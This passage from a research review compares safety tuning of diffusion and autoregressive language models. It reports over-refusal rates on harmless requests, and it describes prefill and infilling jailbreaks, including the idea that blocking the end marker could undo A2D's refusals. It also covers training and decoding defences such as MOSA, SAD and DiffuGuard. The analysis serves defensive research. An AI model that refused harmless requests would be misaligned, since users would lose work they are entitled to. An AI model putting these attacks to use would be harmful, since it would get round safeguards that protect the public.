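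That overlap is weak evidence, since the studies differ in almost everything else. Zhao and colleagues took their harmful answers from a jailbroken copy of the model being tuned, so the answers are typical of what that model would write. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve its abilities. Jeung and colleagues took their pairs from a public dataset. They cite the paper behind PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which the curriculum study found that most preferred answers were unsafe before filtering. Jeung and colleagues describe every preferred answer as safe, which suggests that they filtered the pairs too, but they do not give the number of pairs.

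The A2D paper also tests the method on two autoregressive models, using a simpler form of training in which the model learns to predict the end marker after a harmful opening. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 47.5% to zero for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 46.3% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. A2D's near-perfect prefill results on LLaDA and Dream therefore do not depend on diffusion. They are also weak evidence about likelihood estimates in DPO, since A2D only makes a chosen token more probable and never compares two answers.

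Even among the diffusion models, the four methods were trained differently. Each used different data, and refusal training and supervised tuning used opposite parts of BeaverTails. VRPO used batches of 4 and the others used batches of 16, but VRPO took about three times as much computation per example at each training step. The size of the A2D dataset is uncertain because the paper gives it as 30,000 examples in one place and 3,021 in another. A fairer comparison would train refusals, DPO and A2D on the same harmful requests and answers with the same amount of compute.

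### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also score well on safety tests by refusing too much. Jeung and colleagues checked this with 70 long requests that look harmful but are not. The models complied with these shares of them:

| Safety tuning | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 45.7% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training | 25.7% | 28.6% | 4.3% |
| VRPO on safety pairs | 44.3% | 20.0% | 12.9% |
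| A2D | 47.1% | 54.3% | 12.9% |

On LLaDA, VRPO led to eight more refusals among the 70 requests. That is a drawback, but a general tendency to refuse cannot explain the gain in the prefill test, because refusal training led to 21 more refusals and still left prefill success at 65.8%.

VRPO on LLaDA 1.5 has the opposite problem. The model complied with less than half as many harmless requests as before, while attacks on it remained nearly as successful. It may have learned to react to alarming words in a request without learning much about harmful answers. This is another sign that the run went badly, so LLaDA 1.5 is a poor basis for general conclusions about VRPO.

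A second set of harmless requests used shorter questions, such as how to kill a Python process. A2D caused no refusals on this set, while refusal training and VRPO both caused some. VRPO and A2D only slightly reduced general abilities. On LLaDA, each lowered average mathematics scores by about one point, compared with eleven points for supervised tuning.

### A deep curve with the old answers underneath

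A2D has the best results on every measure of depth that Jeung and colleagues used, but its own theory suggests a weakness. They interpret the trained model as a classifier combined with the original text generator. If $q$ is the model's estimate that the visible text is harmful, it outputs the end marker with probability $q$ and any other token with probability

$$p_\theta(\text{token}) \approx (1-q)\,p_{\mathrm{gen}}(\text{token})$$

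where $p_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction. Suppose $q$ is 0.98 and a harmful word originally had a probability of 0.6. It now has a probability of 0.012. If the base model gave the end marker a probability of 0.001, the KL divergence at this position is about 6.7, which would count as very deep alignment.

But anyone who controls how the model generates text can block the end marker. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add to one then restores the ordinary prediction, with the harmful word at 0.6. Jeung and colleagues tested only prompts that asked for a very long answer or told the model not to use the marker, and these worked no better than the original attack. An attacker who can write text into the middle of an answer, as the infilling test assumes, could probably also block the end marker.

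Neither the KL curve nor the prefill test would reveal this. A fine-tuning test might, because training on a few harmful answers would only have to bring $q$ back down. Jeung and colleagues did not report a fine-tuning test for any of the four methods, so it is still unknown how long the safety gained from VRPO or A2D would survive further training.

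## How the order of generation affects refusals

Llama 2 and LLaDA differ both in how they generate an answer and in how developers compute its likelihood. Because they generate answers differently, one could resist attacks better even if tuning had worked equally well on both. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, followed refusals step by step under both ways of generating text. They used the network's internal activations at each step to derive a signal that tracks its refusal-related state. In harmful answers they found "incomplete internal recovery", in which the internal state moves part of the way back towards refusal but the text shows no sign of it. A detector built on the signal also worked on previously unseen attacks.

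They conclude that the sampling procedure is central to safety, independently of what the model has learned. The cleanest test of this claim keeps one set of weights and changes only the sampler, because autoregressive and diffusion models usually also differ in weights and training data.

### Which predictions the sampler keeps

At each step, LLaDA and Dream normally keep only their most confident predictions and turn the rest back into blanks. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) argue that this rule favours harmful answers. When they gave LLaDA jailbreak prompts, refusal words and compliance words both had high probabilities in a late layer, but at different positions.

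Suppose the model predicts "Here" at the first position with probability 0.60 and "sorry" at the fourth with 0.55. The usual rule always keeps the more probable prediction, "Here", and once the model sees that word, "sorry" may no longer be likely at any position. If the sampler picked one of the two at random, it would keep "sorry" half the time. An autoregressive model can only write the next token, so it never chooses between positions.

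Li and colleagues ran the same weights with both rules. The table shows attack success rates for ready-made jailbreak prompts (WildJailbreak) and for two attacks that plant text inside the answer (PAD and DIJA), along with accuracy on school mathematics, all in percent:

| Model | Predictions kept | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Most confident | 24.0 | 93.7 | 98.7 | 74.7 |
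| | Random | 20.7 | 88.7 | 96.0 | 63.9 |
| Dream | Most confident | 3.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 77.5 |
| | Random | 2.3 | 96.4 | 79.2 | 70.6 |

The sampler affects safety, but the differences are small except for DIJA on Dream, and random choice makes both models worse at mathematics. The paper's introduction cites a larger difference, about 10 points on WildJailbreak, so the size of the effect may depend on the settings.

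Researchers also disagree about whether diffusion itself makes models safer. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* reports that the denoising process gradually suppresses unsafe text, which protects against jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, attribute the apparent robustness to a mismatch between those attacks and the diffusion architecture.

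### The case for middle tokens

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) argues that in diffusion models the middle of an answer matters more for safety than its beginning. The researchers attacked LLaDA by placing a short phrase in its blank answer to 100 harmful questions, either at the start or at the 40th, 80th, 120th or 160th token. The attack succeeded more often the later the phrase was placed. When an agreeable phrase opened the answer, the model often went back to refusing and wrote a short answer. When the phrase was in the middle, the model might begin by refusing but then return to the request so that its text fitted the phrase.

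This contradicts the experiment in *Beyond Token Positions*, where an agreeable phrase did the most harm at the start of LLaDA's answer. The attack success rate fell to 71.9% when Wang and colleagues placed the phrase an eighth of the way through the answer, 51.1% at a quarter and 38.3% at half.

The choice of phrases probably explains much of the conflict. Wang and colleagues used "Sure, here are the following steps:" at every position. Xie and colleagues changed the wording along with the position, using phrases such as "Sure, I can assist you" at the start and "The second step is to" in the middle. A second step implies that a first one exists and that more text will follow, whereas an offer of help barely constrains the rest of the answer. The papers also used different judges. Xie and colleagues' judge scored how useful an answer would be for causing harm, which favours long, detailed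 answers.

### Position in the text and step in generation

Both experiments put the phrase in place before the first denoising step, so neither varied when the text appeared. Even a phrase in the middle of the answer was there before the rest of the answer was generated. Xie and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to middle tokens, but it could equally be caused by text that appears early.

In ordinary use, a token's position in the text and the step at which it is generated are closely linked. Xie and colleagues had LLaDA write 128 tokens in 32 steps and recorded which positions it filled at each step. The average position rose almost linearly for both harmless and harmful prompts. At four tokens per step, the 40th token would typically appear around the tenth step. The models Dream and MMaDA also generated text mostly from left to right. Xie and colleagues suggest that, given only a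 prompt, the next token is easier to predict than one in the middle of an unknown text.

To separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of when it is generated, Li and colleagues forced LLaDA's first token to be "Sorry" at different points of a 64-step generation. Doing this early lowered the attack success rate by about 23 points more than doing it midway. The amount of text already in place can explain the difference, because halfway through a 128-token answer about 64 tokens are visible, and a lone "Sorry" in front of them has little influence.

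Wang and colleagues let the position vary instead. At one chosen step, they checked whether "sorry" or "can't" was the model's top prediction for any blank, and if so, fixed it there. For the base versions of LLaDA and Dream, this improved safety when done in the first few steps but had little effect after the eighth. Part of this decline could come from fewer interventions, because later steps have fewer blanks where a refusal word could be the top prediction.

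| Experiment | Position | Step | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, phrases | Varied, with different wording | Before the first | Later positions |
| Wang and colleagues, phrases | Varied, with the same wording | Before the first | Earlier positions |
| Li and colleagues, "Sorry" | First token | Varied | Earlier steps |
| Wang and colleagues, refusal words | Wherever the model predicts one | Varied | Earlier steps |

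A token's position and the step at which it is generated both seem to matter. The evidence for early steps is consistent across the two studies that varied them, and it fits the early drop in LLaDA's KL curve under every order of generation. The evidence for middle positions comes from one experiment, which also changed the wording. An autoregressive model always generates the first token first, so the experiments on Llama 2 could not show whether position or timing made the opening of its responses so important.

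Early steps matter partly because a refusal can be lost during them. Wang and colleagues found refusal-related predictions during the generation of 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers. But the model finalized such a token in only 4.1% of the unsafe answers, compared with 98% of the safe ones. For Dream, the shares were 2% and 100%. The predictions also lasted about three to four times as long in safe answers. These results suggest that the tuned weights often predict a refusal that the sampler then discards. They do not prove that persistence causes safety, since a refusal word that is already in place makes further refusal words more likely. A decoding method that finalizes persistent refusal predictions early reduced attack success on both models without retraining.

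### Training a refusal into the middle

Xie and colleagues turned their finding into a training method, MOSA (middle-token safety alignment). It uses reinforcement learning to make a refusal likely somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. For each harmful question, it draws one safe sentence $s^+$, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question" followed by an end marker, and one harmful sentence $s^-$. It then slides each sentence along the window and finds the place where it fits best:

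$$R = \max_k \sum_j \log p_\theta(s^+_j \text{ at } k+j) \;-\; \max_k \sum_j \log p_\theta(s^-_j \text{ at } k+j)$$

If the best fit is −4 for the safe sentence and −9 for the harmful one, the reward is 5. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original version. The end marker is meant to cut the answer short even if it has begun harmfully.

The reward resembles DPO more than ordinary reinforcement learning because it compares two supplied texts instead of scoring an answer the model has written. Its sums approximate likelihood more crudely than the ELBO does, because they add up separate predictions for each position and ignore how one token would change the prediction for the next.

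Training used 3,000 harmful questions and took about 12 minutes on two A100 GPUs. For comparison, Xie and colleagues trained a second version in the same way but rewarded refusals at the start of the answer. They tested both against eight jailbreak methods that work through prompts alone. Averaged over the eight, the attack success rates by the paper's own judge were:

| Model | Requests | Before | Refusal at the start | MOSA |
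|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | AdvBench | 73.3% | 29.6% | 6.8% |
| | HarmBench | 73.9% | 29.9% | 8.2% |
| Dream | AdvBench | 64.3% | 25.9% | 5.9% |
| | HarmBench | 63.9% | 26.0% | 5.8% |

Attacks that hid the request in a metaphor or split it into innocent-looking parts worked best against MOSA, with success rates of up to 14.7% on LLaDA. Xie and colleagues think this is because their training questions contained too few disguised requests. Ordinary abilities changed little, with LLaDA's score falling from 69.8 to 68.3 on school mathematics, from 66.4 to 65.9 on general knowledge and from 32.8 to 30.4 on programming.

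The last two columns are a well-controlled comparison because only the rewarded position differs. They show that training beyond the opening helps, as it did for Llama 2. They do not show that the middle matters more than the opening, because a model trained to refuse in the middle may also have kept its original tendency to refuse at the start. It would then have two defences, while the comparison model has only a stronger version of the first. Xie and colleagues also report that some attacked answers began without a refusal, then became incoherent when they reached the trained one, so part of the gain comes from incoherent answers.

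MOSA may also change the step at which the refusal appears. LLaDA fills the positions where it is most confident first, and MOSA training makes it very confident about a refusal between tokens 20 and 60, so it could fill those positions earlier than usual. Xie and colleagues argue that the left-to-right tendency survives training because attackers still could not force chosen words into the middle of the response. Recording the generation order again after training would show directly whether it does.

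They also argue that the method makes no sense for autoregressive models, which must generate the beginning of a response before the middle. But Qi and colleagues did something similar when they trained Llama 2 to refuse after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. A diffusion model can also write the refusal first and the text leading up to it afterward.

### Steering with the weights unchanged

If part of the weakness lies in decoding, changing only the decoding should restore some safety. Yusuf and colleagues' method, the safety-aware denoiser (SAD), corrects the model's predictions using a collection of unsafe texts. It starts from the fact that a model's prediction is a mixture of what it would predict if the finished text were safe and what it would predict if it were unsafe. Solving for the safe part gives

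$$p_{\mathrm{safe}} = p + \beta\,(p - p_{\mathrm{unsafe}})$$

where $\beta$ is the odds that the current draft belongs to an unsafe text. Suppose the model gives a harmful word a probability of 0.6, unsafe texts give it 0.9, and the odds are 0.5. The corrected probability is 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45.

SAD estimates $p_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$ by averaging up to 1,000 unsafe texts, with more weight on those that match the tokens already visible. The exact formula would exclude any text that differs from the draft in even one token, which would leave no texts after a few steps. SAD therefore allows mismatches, so its estimate is approximate. In the jailbreak tests, SAD acted during roughly the first 18 of 64 steps.

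SAD lowered the success rate of PAD from 45.6% to 29.6% on LLaDA and from 43.6% to 29.0% on LLaDA 1.5, but only from 15.4% to 14.8% on Dream. Its effect on DIJA was at most seven points on any of the three models. These figures are for the best setting in each case, so they are somewhat optimistic.

On ready-made jailbreak prompts, LLaDA's refusal rate fell from 87.4% to 6.6% with SAD, while harmful output stayed almost the same (4.6% and 4.2%). SAD therefore did not work by restoring refusals, and the model evidently wrote something else that the judge considered harmless. Yusuf and colleagues caution that their automatic judges may be sensitive to style.

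DiffuGuard, the method of Li and colleagues, has two parts. The first mixes randomness into the choice of which predictions to keep, ranking them by

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,u$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence and $u$ a random number between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ shrinks to zero over the course of generation, so the later text stays coherent. With $\alpha = 0.3$, "sorry" at 0.55 would beat "Here" at 0.60 about 39% of the time, instead of never.

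The second part compares the network's internal state for the full prompt with its state for the bare request. If the two states differ too much, it blanks out 90% of the first block of text and has the model fill it in again, with the original tokens forbidden. LLaDA wrote its 128-token answers as a single block in these tests, so the repair rewrote nearly the whole answer.

Across four models and six types of attack, DiffuGuard lowered the average success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a system prompt that instructs the model to refuse harmful requests lowered it to 14.7%, the paper's headline figure, but that prompt by itself lowered the rate to about 33%. On LLaDA, randomness lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak prompts from 24.0% to 21.0%, and the repair did not lower it further. The repair accounted for almost the entire drop in DIJA's success rate on the same model, from 98.7%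 to 51.9%. Attackers who tuned their prompts to evade the internal check regained much of their success.

These results support only part of the claim that decoding is to blame. Randomness uses only what the model has already computed, and its benefit on LLaDA was small at this setting. The larger gains relied on extra information, either a collection of unsafe texts or a copy of the request without the attacker's additions. Such methods would improve safety even if the original sampler already made the best use of the weights. Changing the order of generation also did little to stop the infilling attack in Jeung and colleagues' tests.

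Decoding affects models with exact likelihoods too, as the repeated-sampling attack on Llama 2 showed. Researchers who use only a single sampler for each model could therefore mistake a difference in decoding for a difference in how deeply tuning changed the weights.
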